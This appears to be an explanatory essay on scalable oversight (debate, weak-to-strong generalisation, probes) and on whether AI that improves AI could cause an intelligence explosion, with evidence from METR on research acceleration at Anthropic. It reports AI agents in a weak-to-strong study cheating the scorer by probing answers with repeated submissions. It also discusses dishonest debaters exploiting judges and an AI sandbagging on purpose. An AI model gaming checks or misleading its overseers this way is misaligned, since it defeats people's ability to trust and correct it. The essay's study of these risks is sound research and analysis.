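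Results also get worse as the difference in ability grows. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, 2025) estimated how often a chain of overseers would succeed if each trusted model checked a somewhat stronger one, which then became the overseer for the next. The final system was 400 Elo points stronger than the first overseer, an advantage that would give a chess player an expected score of about 91 per cent. The chain's estimated success rate was 51.7 per cent in debate and between 9.4 and 13.5 per cent in three other games, one of which involved hidden flaws in computer code. The rates were lower still for stronger systems.

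All these experiments use questions with known answers because researchers need the answers to score the judge. The debaters argue for a side because they are prompted or rewarded to do so. A superintelligence with its own aims might lose on purpose or persuade people in ways no current model has found, and success with today's debaters would not rule that out.

### Weak-to-strong generalisation

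Debate is meant to improve the supervisor's judgment. In work on weak-to-strong generalisation, researchers test whether a stronger model can learn the intended behaviour from a supervisor that makes mistakes. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) introduced the experiment in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* while working in OpenAI's Superalignment team. They trained a small model, which stood in for human supervisors, on a task and had it label new examples. They then trained a much larger model on those labels, including the incorrect ones.

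The large model could learn to copy the errors in the labels. But it may already have learned a good deal about the task in pretraining, in which case the labels only have to indicate which task to do. Suppose a teacher with weak French marks the work of a student who grew up in Paris. The student may work out that the aim is correct French and ignore the teacher's mistakes, or may learn to reproduce them to get better marks.

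Burns and colleagues measured the outcome by the share of the performance gap recovered:

PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

The ceiling is the score the same large model gets when it trains on correct labels. If the weak supervisor scores 60, the student trained on its labels scores 70 and the ceiling is 80, the student has recovered (70 − 60) / (80 − 60), or 50 per cent, of the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling. A student that scored 60 would have recovered none of it.

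In the 2023 experiments, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap on language tasks when its supervisor was a model at the level of GPT-2, which OpenAI had released four years earlier. It recovered nearly 80 per cent when the researchers added a training term that encouraged it to be confident in its own predictions. It recovered much less when predicting which chatbot replies people would prefer, a task closer to how companies train assistants. The team took this as evidence that ordinary training on human feedback would probably work poorly for superhuman models.

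Burns and colleagues also explained why their experiment might be too easy. GPT-4 was trained on a great deal of text by people who were good at the tasks, so it could easily draw on the knowledge it needed. Nobody has written superhuman-level text to train a future model on. GPT-4 also probably learned little about the mistakes a small model makes, whereas a superhuman model would have learned a lot about human mistakes and could imitate them more easily.

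Later papers describe in more detail how the method fails. According to *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), the main limits come from the weak supervisor and the training objective, and training for too long makes the student copy the supervisor's errors. *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment* (2026) examines cases where the strong model is confidently wrong about something the weak model is unsure of. A supervisor would be least able to notice these errors, and they would hardly affect the average score.

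AI systems have recently done some of this research themselves. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave the problem to nine agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Two of the human researchers first spent seven days tuning four existing methods on a set of chatbot replies, and recovered 23 per cent of the gap at best. The agents proposed their own ideas, ran experiments and shared results on a forum. They recovered 97 per cent within five days, at a cost of about $18,000.

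The 97 per cent figure should be discounted somewhat, because the agents could submit answers for scoring as often as they liked and used this to cheat. For instance, an agent could change only one answer and see whether its score went up, which revealed the correct answer. None of the researchers had predicted these tricks, and the agents found new ones after the team tried to prevent them. Wen and colleagues therefore tested two of the agents' ideas on new sets of mathematics and programming problems. The best idea worked on both, while the other worked only on mathematics.

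Wen and colleagues also adapted one of the leading ideas to Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's real training systems. The improvement was half a point, too small to distinguish from noise. They suspect that they did not draw out the larger model's knowledge properly, and they may be right. But the original experiments used a student with four billion parameters and a supervisor with half a billion, both tiny by current standards. If a method doesn't carry over from models this small to one already on sale, there is little reason yet to expect it to carry over to a superintelligence.

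The experiment shows how AI might speed up safety research, and some people at the frontier companies hope to automate that research as AI gets harder to understand. Conitzer sees a contradiction in automating all of it. People would first have to build the AI that does the rest of the research, and they would have to get that last piece of their own safety research right without its help. The agents' cheating is a concrete example of the risk. Wen and colleagues caught it in a problem with known answers, but it could be harder to catch when the answers are unknown.

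### Looking inside models, and reasoning about ideal agents

Interpretability might let supervisors check a model without judging its answers. If researchers could tell from a network's internal activity that it represents a statement as false, they could detect deceptive answers about physics that no person understands.

One of the agents' methods in the experiment by Wen and colleagues used a similar approach. The strong model processed each pair of chatbot replies in both orders. The method then trained a probe, a simple classifier that takes the model's internal activity as input, to look for a pattern that reversed when the replies changed places. This required no labels, because the order of the replies should not change which one is better. Examples where the probe's answer matched the weak supervisor's counted for more in training. The method recovered 93 per cent of the gap.

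Besides using the probe, the method searched for better parameters and combined sixteen trained models, so it is unclear how much of the result came from reading the model's internal activity. A more basic problem is that the probe can separate the replies into two groups but cannot identify which is better. The method therefore assumed that the weak supervisor was right more often than not. That is reasonable for chatbot replies, but people might be wrong most of the time about a subject far beyond them, and the probe would then give them false confidence.

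Interpretability research examines real models directly, so unlike research on debate, it doesn't need a stand-in for the supervisor. Future models may not resemble these, however. Current models learn largely from human writing, so it isn't surprising that researchers find recognisable concepts inside them. Conitzer suggests that a much more capable AI might understand the world in ways people cannot follow, and compares consulting people about its decisions to asking a dog whether the family should move to Japan or Turkey. A probe built to look for human concepts could miss the concepts most important to such a system.

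Theorists reason about ideal agents, which pursue a goal as well as their resources allow, instead of using stand-ins for superintelligence. Some study the limits of self-improvement. Others treat debate before a judge as a game and ask whether an agent that tries only to win would tell the truth. One obstacle is the obfuscated argument, a persuasive case whose flaw the judge cannot easily find. In 2025 Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed a new form of debate meant to reduce this problem.

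A more recent theoretical result, by Voudouris and colleagues in 2026, is that a dishonest debater can learn to win by exploiting a kind of mistake the judge makes repeatedly. Random mistakes would tend to cancel out over many debates. The researchers suggested that a jury of varied judges might help, since its members would be less likely to share a weakness.

Carro and colleagues tested how well groups of human and AI judges evaluate debates. When people combined their answers by weighted voting, accuracy rose from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent, the best result for human judges in the study. Groups of AI judges did not improve significantly under any voting or discussion rule, even when the groups were larger. In discussions among similar judges, those in the minority were more likely to give up a right answer than to correct a wrong one. The opposite was true among varied judges. A company that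 uses many copies of one model to check a more capable system could therefore find the group easier to mislead than its size suggests.

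## Could AI that improves AI cause an intelligence explosion?

For AI research to set off an intelligence explosion, each improvement has to speed up later research by more than the growing difficulty of the problems slows it down. Economists can state that condition exactly, and a few have tried to estimate whether it is met. Their estimates lean towards an explosion once AI does all the research, but they are based on little data, and a shortage of computing power for experiments could prevent one anyway.

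### The premise that Good left out

Good's argument of 1965 is short. Written out as premises, it runs:

1. People will build a machine that surpasses any person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing such machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So the machine can design a better machine than people can, which means a better one than itself, since people designed it.
4. Each gain in ability makes the next gain at least as easy.
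5. So ability rises faster and faster and leaves people far behind.

Good thought that the explosion would "unquestionably" follow, but he never stated the fourth premise, on which the argument most depends. Suppose people build a machine with an ability of 100, and it designs one with an ability of 150. The next two machines have abilities of 175 and 187.5. Every machine designs a better one than itself, as Good said, but each gain is half the previous one, so ability never reaches 200. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) makes the same objection, that an explosion need not follow if ideas become harder to find or if some part of the loop becomes a bottleneck.

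The philosopher David Chalmers gave a more careful version of the argument in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010). He argued that human-level AI will exist before long, that AI more intelligent than any person will follow soon after, and that this will soon lead to AI as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. He qualified each step with "absent defeaters", since a disaster or a decision to stop could interrupt the sequence. Chalmers counted anything within decades as "soon", so his conclusion allows for progress slow enough that few people would call it an explosion.

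Chalmers supported the last step with a "proportionality thesis", which holds that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If people can build a machine 10 per cent more intelligent than themselves, that machine can build one 10 per cent more intelligent than itself, and the twenty-fifth machine in the series is more than ten times as intelligent as people. The argument does not need a single scale of intelligence, because it works for any ability, provided that having more of it helps to build systems with still more and that other abilities tend to rise with it. Skill at AI research is the obvious candidate. But Chalmers had no measurements to show that the thesis is true, and he recognised that diminishing returns could make it false.

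### When research speeds itself up

Economists had already studied how research effort turns into technical progress. Cunningham and colleagues start from a 1995 model by the economist Charles Jones and apply it to AI. Let A stand for the quality of AI software, measured for instance by how little computation it takes to train a model of a given ability. If A doubles, half the computation is enough. Let L stand for research effort. Then

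growth rate of A = c × L^λ × A^(−β)

where c is a constant. The exponent λ (lambda) describes how much extra effort helps. If λ is 0.6, twice as many researchers make progress only about 1.5 times as fast, because some of them duplicate each other's work or have to wait for each other's results. The exponent β (beta) describes how quickly the remaining problems get harder. If β is 0.5, a research team of fixed size takes 41 per cent longer over each doubling of A than over the one before.

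Now suppose that AI does all the research. Better software allows the same chips to run more AI researchers, or better ones, so L rises in proportion to A. The equation becomes

growth rate of A = c′ × A^(λ − β)

with a new constant, c′. The outcome depends on the ratio r = λ/β. Progress accelerates if r is above 1, continues at a steady rate if r is exactly 1, and slows down if r is below 1. This is Good's missing premise in a form that researchers can test.

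If λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, then r = 1.2. Each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.1, or about 1.07, so each doubling takes about 7 per cent less time than the last. If the first takes six months, the second takes 5.6 months and the third 5.2. Because the times shrink by a constant factor, infinitely many of them add up to a finite total of 6 / (1 − 0.933), or about 90 months, so software quality in the model becomes infinite within about 7.5 years.

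With λ = 0.4 and the same β, r is 0.8 and each doubling takes about 7 per cent longer than the last.

| Doublings of A completed | Time taken if r = 1.2 | Next doubling takes | Time taken if r = 0.8 | Next doubling takes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.7 years | 3 months | 7 years | 1 year |
| 20 | 5.6 years | 6 weeks | 21 years | 2 years |
| 30 | 6.5 years | 3 weeks | 49 years | 4 years |

The two cases eventually diverge enormously, but after two doublings they are less than a month apart, and an observer could not tell which one was under way.

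The infinity is a sign that the model no longer describes reality. Thirty doublings would make software a billion times better, and nobody knows whether it has that much room to improve. As software approaches physical and computational limits, r must eventually fall below 1, so the practical question is how much software would improve before then.

### What r might be

If research effort and software quality both grow at steady rates, r is the growth rate of software quality divided by that of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues collect estimates of both, and the range is wide. Staff numbers at frontier companies grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025. The following values of r assume 2.5-fold growth, the middle of that range, and count staff as the only input. One estimate, that pretraining methods improve threefold a year, gives r of about 1.2. Another, that the whole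 training process improves tenfold a year, gives 2.5. A third study found that methods for small models had improved only 1.5-fold a year, which gives 0.4. Counting computing power as an input too would lower all three figures, since the stock of chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year, faster than the staff.

The best-known estimate appeared on 28 September 2026 in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter et al., 2026), a paper by 22 authors including the deep learning pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Its figures come from a study by Ho and Whitfill, who found central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 in three subfields of AI research. The 90 per cent ranges are wide, at 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and 1.1 to 3.2. Only the third excludes values below 1, where diminishing returns would be strong enough to make progress fade.

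To estimate how fast progress might accelerate, Chan and colleagues averaged these figures across the three subfields, which gave λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. The difference is 0.39, so each doubling takes 2^(−0.39), or about 76 per cent, as long as the last. They assumed the first doubling would take 4.5 months, roughly how long recent software improvements have taken to double training efficiency. After about 17 months, progress would be ten times as fast as today.

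Chan and colleagues present the 17 months as what would happen after full automation if r stayed at this level and no other bottleneck appeared, so it should not be read as a forecast. The figure is also less robust than r. These averages give an r of about 1.4, not far above the 1.2 of the earlier example, in which a tenfold speed-up would take almost seven years. Most of the difference in time comes from the gap between λ and β, which cannot be read from r alone. A λ of 1.40 also means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast. That is hard to reconcile with duplicated work, which Chan and colleagues list as a reason to expect diminishing returns. With λ at 0.6 and r unchanged, the tenfold speed-up would take about three years. The original numbers also imply infinite software quality at around month 19, so the 17-month result comes from just before the model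 breaks down.

Chan and colleagues acknowledge weaknesses in the estimates of r. Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by counting authors who had published in a subfield, which misses useful work in neighbouring fields. They also measured how efficiently models are trained, but the number of AI researchers a company can run depends on how efficiently models run once trained. Computing power was also growing quickly during the period, and some methods are much more useful at large scale. The transformer, for example, brings larger gains when used with a lot of computation. Some of the progress attributed to software may therefore have come partly from hardware, which would make r too high.

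Other errors would make estimates of r too low. Most estimates leave out progress made after pretraining. The model also treats a more capable AI researcher as equivalent to a larger number of ordinary ones, though a brilliant researcher may do work that no number of mediocre ones could. These errors could offset the ones that make r too high, but nobody has shown that they do.

### Whether computing power would run out

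AI researchers have to run experiments, which need chips. By one estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, OpenAI used 90 per cent of its research computing in 2024 for experiments and 10 per cent for final training runs. A company that suddenly had a million AI researchers would still have the same number of chips for them to share.

How much this matters depends on whether research effort can replace computing power. Economists often describe such a relationship with a function in which ρ (rho), the substitution parameter, sets how easily one input replaces the other:

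Y = [½ L^ρ + ½ K^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here Y is research output, L is effort, K is computing power for experiments, and the two inputs have equal weight. If ρ is 1, a unit of effort can fully replace a unit of computing. Below zero, the inputs are complements, like bicycle frames and wheels, and a shortage of one limits what the other can achieve. With ρ = −1, the formula simplifies to

Y = 2 / (1/L + 1/K)

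If effort (L) and K both start at 1, output (Y) is also 1. With K held at 1, ten times the effort raises output to 1.82, a hundred times raises it to 1.98, and a million times brings it close to its limit of 2. In the growth model with λ = 0.6, doubling effective research input would make progress about 1.5 times as fast. Progress would then slow as the problems got harder, even though r alone suggested an explosion.

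The ceiling is very sensitive to ρ. At −0.5, unlimited effort could raise output fourfold, and at −0.1, about a thousandfold, which would hardly be a constraint in practice. At zero or above, there is no ceiling. Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate how easily AI companies can replace computing with labour, using changes in the relative prices of the two, but Cunningham and colleagues describe the findings as inconclusive. Chan and colleagues conclude from the same work that software alone could not cause an explosion if useful experiments had to grow in step with the largest training runs.

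One reply is that AI systems doing research would use the chips better. They could learn more from small experiments, stop unpromising runs early or look for improvements that can be worked out without an experiment. Researchers already predict the loss of a large model from small ones, so some findings from small experiments carry over. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, consider it plausible that software progress could keep accelerating on a fixed stock of hardware. More efficient training also reduces the compute an experiment needs, but this helps less if a useful experiment must be a fixed fraction of the size of a frontier model. Companies will then use the efficiency gain to build a larger frontier model, and the experiments will grow with it.

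The other reply is that companies could get more chips. *Three types of intelligence explosion* separates a loop in which AI improves software from two slower loops, one in which it improves chip design and one in which it improves chip production. It describes the production loop as the slowest and probably the last that AI will automate, because making more chips requires new factories. The three loops together might sustain an acceleration even if software progress alone died out. Even before any factory is fully automated, better models can earn more revenue, which pays for more chips. An explosion that had to wait for new factories would give people years to notice it, though it could still end in superintelligence.

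Progress at Anthropic has recently sped up without faster growth in its training compute. Davidson (2026) argues in *Updates from METR report* that this counts against the most extreme view, that extra research labour barely helps unless computing power also grows faster. It does not test the more moderate view that a shortage of computing power would cap progress at several times today's pace. Davidson, whose earlier work did much to make the idea of a software explosion respectable, thinks the matter "could still go either way".

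### Fast progress without a self-sustaining loop

Until AI does all the research, r alone cannot show whether acceleration will sustain itself, because L depends on people as well as machines. Cunningham and colleagues therefore trace a loop in which better software produces more capable models, the models make researchers more productive, and the researchers improve the software further. The strength of the loop is the product of the elasticities at each step, where an elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity caused by a 1 per cent change in another. If a 1 per cent improvement in software raises the pace at which software advances by more than 1 per cent, counting all routes together, acceleration can sustain itself without more people or chips.

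They turned this into a threshold using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. AI progress would become self-sustaining if each extra point on the index made AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. From reports of how much AI helps engineers, they estimate that the actual gain has been about 9 per cent per point since coding agents appeared. Over ten points, productivity would grow by a factor of 2.4 at that rate, compared with a factor of 4 at the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues call this a back-of-the-envelope calculation, but report ample evidence that the gain per point has been rising, so the threshold could be close.

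Even a self-sustaining acceleration might be narrow, with AI becoming very good at making training cheaper but improving slowly at work that no program can check. The acceleration could also be temporary. If the cost of training a model is split equally between two processes and AI can improve only one, the other half of the cost remains, so overall efficiency can at most double. Some improvements also have low limits. Code that already uses 50 per cent of a chip's capacity can only get twice as fast.

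Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, reached a similar threshold by a different route, with a reproduction number like the one that epidemiologists use for infections:

R = χ × a / σ

In this model, a is how much a small gain in AI capability could raise later research productivity, χ (chi) is the fraction of that benefit that survives review, testing and deployment, and σ (sigma) is how much harder the gain makes further progress. Suppose a gain could raise productivity by 20 per cent, three fifths of the benefit survives, and further progress becomes 10 per cent harder. Then R = χa/σ = 0.6 × 20 / 10 = 1.2, and the effect of the gain grows from one development cycle to the next. If human reviewers became overwhelmed and let only two fifths through, R would be 0.8 and the effect would die away, even though the AI was just as capable.

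In this model, more money, researchers or chips can speed up progress without changing R, because they allow more improvement per year but also use up the easier ideas sooner. So fast progress does not prove that the loop is amplifying itself, and a loop that has just started amplifying itself may look like ordinary progress for some time. This is a reason for caution about extrapolations such as the one in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), in which superintelligence arrives within a year if the acceleration at Anthropic compounds.

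In Burtsev's model, the time needed to build each system also limits the speed of an explosion. However many researchers a company has, an improvement cannot help to build the next system until the system containing it exists. With R at 1.2, the improvement's effect can grow by at most about 20 per cent per cycle, so a company that needs six months to build each new system would see a much slower explosion than one that needs six days. The amplification also stops if problems get harder faster than AI gets more useful, until some new approach makes easier problems available.

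Companies also learn from each other, and Burtsev shows that this can matter more than what any one company does. If two companies each have an R of 0.7 from their own improvements and gain another 0.4 from the other's, neither would sustain an acceleration alone, but together they have a combined R of 1.1. A regulator that inspected each company separately could find both below the threshold and miss the acceleration.

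### Thorstad and Chollet

The philosopher David Thorstad, in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), argues that an intelligence explosion is an extraordinary claim for which its defenders have offered little evidence. Their argument requires growth to keep accelerating over a long period, but research in most fields gets harder as it advances. Thorstad cites *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, a 2020 study by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, which found that maintaining the regular doubling of computer chip density now takes more than 18 times as much research effort as it did in the early 1970s.

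The best reply uses the same figures. Research effort on chips rose about 18-fold, or a little over four doublings, while chip density doubled about twenty times, which implies an r of around 5. Ideas got harder to find, but not nearly fast enough to prevent an explosion if chips had been able to do the research. (Bloom and colleagues measured effort by spending, which includes equipment as well as people, so the figure for researchers alone would be lower.) In other fields, such as agriculture, returns have diminished far more quickly. Thorstad fairly criticises Good and Chalmers for assuming a favourable r, but he has not shown that r is below 1 for AI.

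Thorstad also argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than the resources behind it. Exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains in the ratings of chess programs. But chess ratings are logarithmic, so every extra 400 points multiplies the odds of winning by ten. Growth can look linear or exponential depending on the scale, which is why economists prefer to measure the effect on research. The claim that a limited explosion is possible also needs less evidence. In the calculation by Chan and colleagues, a tenfold speed-up requires software to become a few hundred times better, and training methods have already improved by a comparable factor. By one measure that Cunningham and colleagues give, the computation needed to match GPT-2's pretraining loss fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026.

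In *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017), François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the programming library Keras, objected to the whole idea of a mind improving itself. He argued that intelligence is always adapted to particular problems and depends on a body, an environment and a culture, so a human brain alone could not invent much. He added that people with exceptionally high IQs rarely achieve anything in proportion, and that it took a whole civilisation to produce the computer. That civilisation already improves itself, since scientists build better tools for science, but Chollet thinks its progress has been roughly linear even though the resources devoted to it have grown exponentially.

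This argument works well against the idea of a lone machine reasoning its way to superintelligence, but less well against current plans, in which millions of AI systems would share results, use tools and run experiments inside a company that already has a research culture. If inventions come from societies, the ability to quickly create a very large society of researchers is a reason to expect more inventions. To start the loop, the systems would need skill at only one kind of problem, not unlimited general intelligence. Chollet's observation about linear scientific progress is harder to dismiss. It amounts to a low estimate of r for science as a whole, and AI would have to be an unusually favourable field for that estimate not to apply.

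*AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (Luuk, 2026) argues that a more intelligent researcher chooses better hypotheses but takes just as long to test each one. In Luuk's simulations, an ordinary agent identified the best available idea 10 per cent of the time and otherwise picked at random, while a superintelligent one identified it 90 per cent of the time. The superintelligent agent can then be at most nine times as fast, however difficult the field. When each test took a hundred times longer, as physical experiments might, even an agent that always chose perfectly needed about 95 times as long to finish.

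Part of that result follows from Luuk's assumption that the agents cannot design shorter tests or learn more from each one. Luuk also accepts that the bottleneck is weaker in purely digital work, which includes most AI research. But AI research has slow experiments too, because frontier training runs can last three months or more. Companies might avoid some of the delay by repeatedly improving the same model after pretraining, though nobody knows how much a model can be improved this way.

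### Models that learn from themselves, and research taste

A loop of AI improving AI could also fail because each model is worse than the last. If each model trains only on text written by the previous one, errors accumulate and rare knowledge disappears. Suppose a fact appears on average once in every thousand sentences, and a model writes a thousand sentences to train its successor. There is a 37 per cent chance that none contains the fact, and once it is missing, no later model can recover it. Shumailov and colleagues demonstrated this effect, called model collapse, in 2024 by training a series of language models, each on the previous one's output, until the text became repetitive nonsense.

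Chen and colleagues also cite a well-known finding that language models mostly cannot correct their own reasoning without external feedback, and that trying can make their answers worse. In another study they cite, nine models revised literary translations in seven language pairs. The revisions mainly improved fluency, style and terminology, and did much less to correct mistakes. Each model also shifted the text towards its own typical way of writing. Most recent systems in the survey therefore use an outside check, such as running a program or looking up a source.

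The reply is that AI research has outside checks. Researchers can measure whether a proposed training method lowers the loss on unseen text, regardless of what the model that proposed it predicted. Model collapse is also much less of a problem when companies keep human writing in the training data and add checked material to it. This reply answers the objection only where a program can score the result. Elsewhere, a loop of AI improving AI could make models more confident without making them better.

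The remaining human contribution may be research taste, the ability to judge which problems are worth working on. Chen and colleagues divide this into two difficulties. One is predicting whether an idea will succeed, which researchers can eventually check by trying it. The other is deciding what is worth testing, which no existing measure captures. They also mention "scientific amnesia", in which systems behave better from one research campaign to the next without accumulating knowledge of method.

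There is some evidence that AI can acquire the first kind of taste. Chan and colleagues cite studies in which AI systems were, in some situations, better than human experts at predicting which research ideas would work and which next steps were worth taking. This seems to conflict with the benchmark in which twelve frontier models overrated research proposals, but comparing two ideas may be easier than judging whether one is sound. People who believe in an intelligence explosion can concede that the second kind will remain human and still expect a large acceleration. If people had to keep 10 per cent of the work and AI made the other 90 per cent instantaneous, research would go ten times as fast. It could go no faster until AI took over the rest, so if human taste were always needed, there would be one large speed-up rather than an explosion.

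### How firmly the 22 authors hold their view

Chan and colleagues considered most of these obstacles and concluded, without giving a probability, that an intelligence explosion is possible and serious enough to prepare for. They found the evidence on diminishing returns favourable but limited, and the evidence on computing power mixed. They had no direct evidence on slow processes such as training runs, and no data on which research tasks would be hard to automate. They also noted that the supply of internet text will grow too slowly to support even the current pace of progress after 2028, so the loop would then have to rely on material that models generate and check themselves.

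They estimate that one company could run the equivalent of millions of top researchers. They divided the output that OpenAI's chips could generate, about 10 trillion tokens a day, by the roughly 500,000 tokens that a model used on research tasks of up to eight hours. This gives 20 million researchers, with a possible tenfold error in either direction. The calculation assumes that expert-level AI will cost no more to run than today's models and that the company will use all its capacity for research, leaving none for paying customers. Even a hundredth of the result would far exceed the few thousand researchers that frontier companies now employ, but how much they could do would depend on the compute bottleneck.

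They wrote "could" throughout, but some coverage was less careful. Olson (2026), in *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"*, wrote at one point that, according to the paper, self-improving AI "will create" an explosion, although she explained in the same article that the researchers consider it far from certain. Much of the attention went to the names on the paper, which include Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. Everyone signed in a personal capacity, according to Stan (2026) in *The window for action may close*. Their agreement is good evidence that people close to the work take the possibility seriously, but it adds little to the estimate of r, which comes from the same published study no matter who cites it.

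Better data from the companies would help, and Chan and colleagues want governments to require it, including how companies divide their research budgets between people, experiments and running AI systems that do research. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, is less hopeful that such data would settle the argument. It found no consensus among experts on whether AI progress is more likely to accelerate or level off as AI does more of the research. Experts with different assumptions about how AI research works can interpret the same speed-up as the early part of an accelerating curve or as a temporary gain from automating the easiest tasks first.

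## Is AI already speeding up AI research?

AI is probably already speeding up AI research, at least at one company. By late 2026 AI was writing most of the code at the leading AI companies, and Anthropic's models were improving perhaps twice as fast as before. Nobody had shown that progress would keep accelerating by itself.

Reports tend to confuse the share of code that AI writes, the productivity of individual researchers, the pace at which models improve, and a self-sustaining loop in which AI improves AI. The share of code alone is almost no guide to how fast models are improving or whether the gain will last. Suppose a laboratory uses AI to write nine tenths of its code. Its researchers can set up an experiment in an afternoon instead of two days, but the experiments then wait for chips, so the laboratory's models improve only 10 per cent faster than before. Next year the gain may grow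 if better models help to shorten the wait, or it may vanish as the easy ideas run out.

### How much of the code AI writes

AI completed 91.3 per cent of code changes at Google DeepMind as of September 2026, according to *AI 开始“自我改进”，我们真的完了……吗？* (2026), an article on the Chinese site Huxiu (虎嗅网). Anthropic and OpenAI gave figures of between 80 and 90 per cent. But only 11.9 per cent of Google DeepMind's merge requests, which are proposals to add a change to the shared code, went through with fewer than three rounds of human instruction. For the other 88.1 per cent, people had to set the direction, correct the AI several times or rewrite core parts.

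Both figures can be true because an engineer can direct a change without typing any of it. Three short instructions were enough for a change to count towards the 88 per cent, so that figure does not mean that people did 88 per cent of the work.

Anthropic instead measures how much code its engineers ship. *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that they ship eight times as much per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, started a discussion of what that implies. Suppose coding took half of an engineer's time, and every piece of code also needs a fixed amount of other work, such as deciding what to build. Then even instant coding could only double the output. To ship eight times as much, engineers must have got faster at the other work too, or started shipping code they would not previously have thought worth writing. If much of the increase is marginal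 code, the eightfold figure greatly overstates the gain to research.

### Trials with programmers

METR measured productivity directly in a randomised trial between February and June 2025. Experienced open-source developers listed tasks they meant to do on their own projects, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. Tasks took 19 per cent longer when developers could use AI, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 2 to 39 per cent.

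The result is out of date, though it is still often quoted as current. METR began a second trial with newer tools in August 2025 and published the results in February 2026. The trial covered more than 800 tasks and 57 developers, ten of them from the first study. The returning developers now took 18 per cent less time with AI (between 38 per cent less and 9 per cent more), and the new recruits took 4 per cent less (between 15 per cent less and 9 per cent more). Neither result rules out zero effect.

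METR thinks the new figures are probably too low, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30 and 50 per cent of those surveyed admitted to holding back tasks they did not want to do by hand. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take twenty.

A few missing tasks of that kind can hide most of the effect. Suppose a developer has eight tasks that take 5 hours each by hand and 4.5 with AI, and two that take 20 hours each by hand and 2 with AI. AI cuts the total for all ten from 80 hours to 40. If she submits only the first eight to the trial, the measured saving is 10 per cent instead of 50.

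The trial had other problems. METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have discouraged some developers, and people who ran several agents at once found it hard to report how long a task had taken. METR has considered giving people fixed tasks, running shorter and better-paid trials, or assigning each developer to work entirely with or without AI. Even with these changes, we would learn little about a frontier company unless its researchers took part, using the unreleased models they work with.

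Even an accurate measure of speed can overstate productivity, because people using AI take on extra tasks that AI does quickly but that were not worth doing before. In a survey of AI use in May 2026, METR asked separately about speed and about the value of the finished work to the respondent's team.

Self-reported speedups are much larger than those measured in the trials. In informal Slack polls in October 2026, Anthropic staff, voting with emoji, reported that the company's best internal model made them about twelve times faster at their own work on average. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, compares earlier self-reports by Anthropic staff of a twofold and then a fourfold gain with outside estimates of about 1.6. In May 2026, METR reviewed an Anthropic risk report and found that the report's staff survey provided little evidence, partly because the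 sample was small and people answer such questions badly.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The fullest evidence on the pace of model improvement is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, and they interviewed about fifteen employees. Anthropic gave them data on pretraining, reinforcement learning, training compute and staffing, as well as benchmark scores for unreleased models and forecasts for a future one. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models. It took no payment, but Anthropic let it use released models for free in the analysis.

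METR plotted the scores of Anthropic's models over time on AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. It included unreleased models, for which it could use the date when most employees got access. Scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before.

The confidence interval for the 1.9 estimate runs from 1.5 to 2.8, but Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, notes that this covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumptions about how the difficulty of benchmark tasks is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. When it included other developers' models, the estimate was 1.4. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives METR's two possible reasons for the gap: the index may have understated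 Anthropic's earlier models, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Well-specified tasks have a clear goal and a result somebody can grade, so the finding may not extend to open-ended work.

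METR also estimated, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the speed-up by October 2026. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It thought factors other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025. One researcher at Anthropic said hiring was probably the biggest factor. Another said people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they tried far more with AI.

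Readers cannot check the 80 per cent figure because Anthropic, which had the right to remove non-public information, redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including estimates of progress in algorithms and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said such details could help other developers go faster. METR could publish its main conclusions and disclose where the redactions mattered, but it acknowledged that the public has to rely on its judgment more than would be ideal. Anthropic also cancelled a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion.

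That leaves the public with a graph and the opinion of a small team that saw much more than the graph. Reasonable choices in interpreting the graph give anything from almost no acceleration to nearly threefold. The team's opinion deserves weight because METR had no obvious reason to exaggerate. One team member had received a job offer from Anthropic but declined it and had a colleague review the work.

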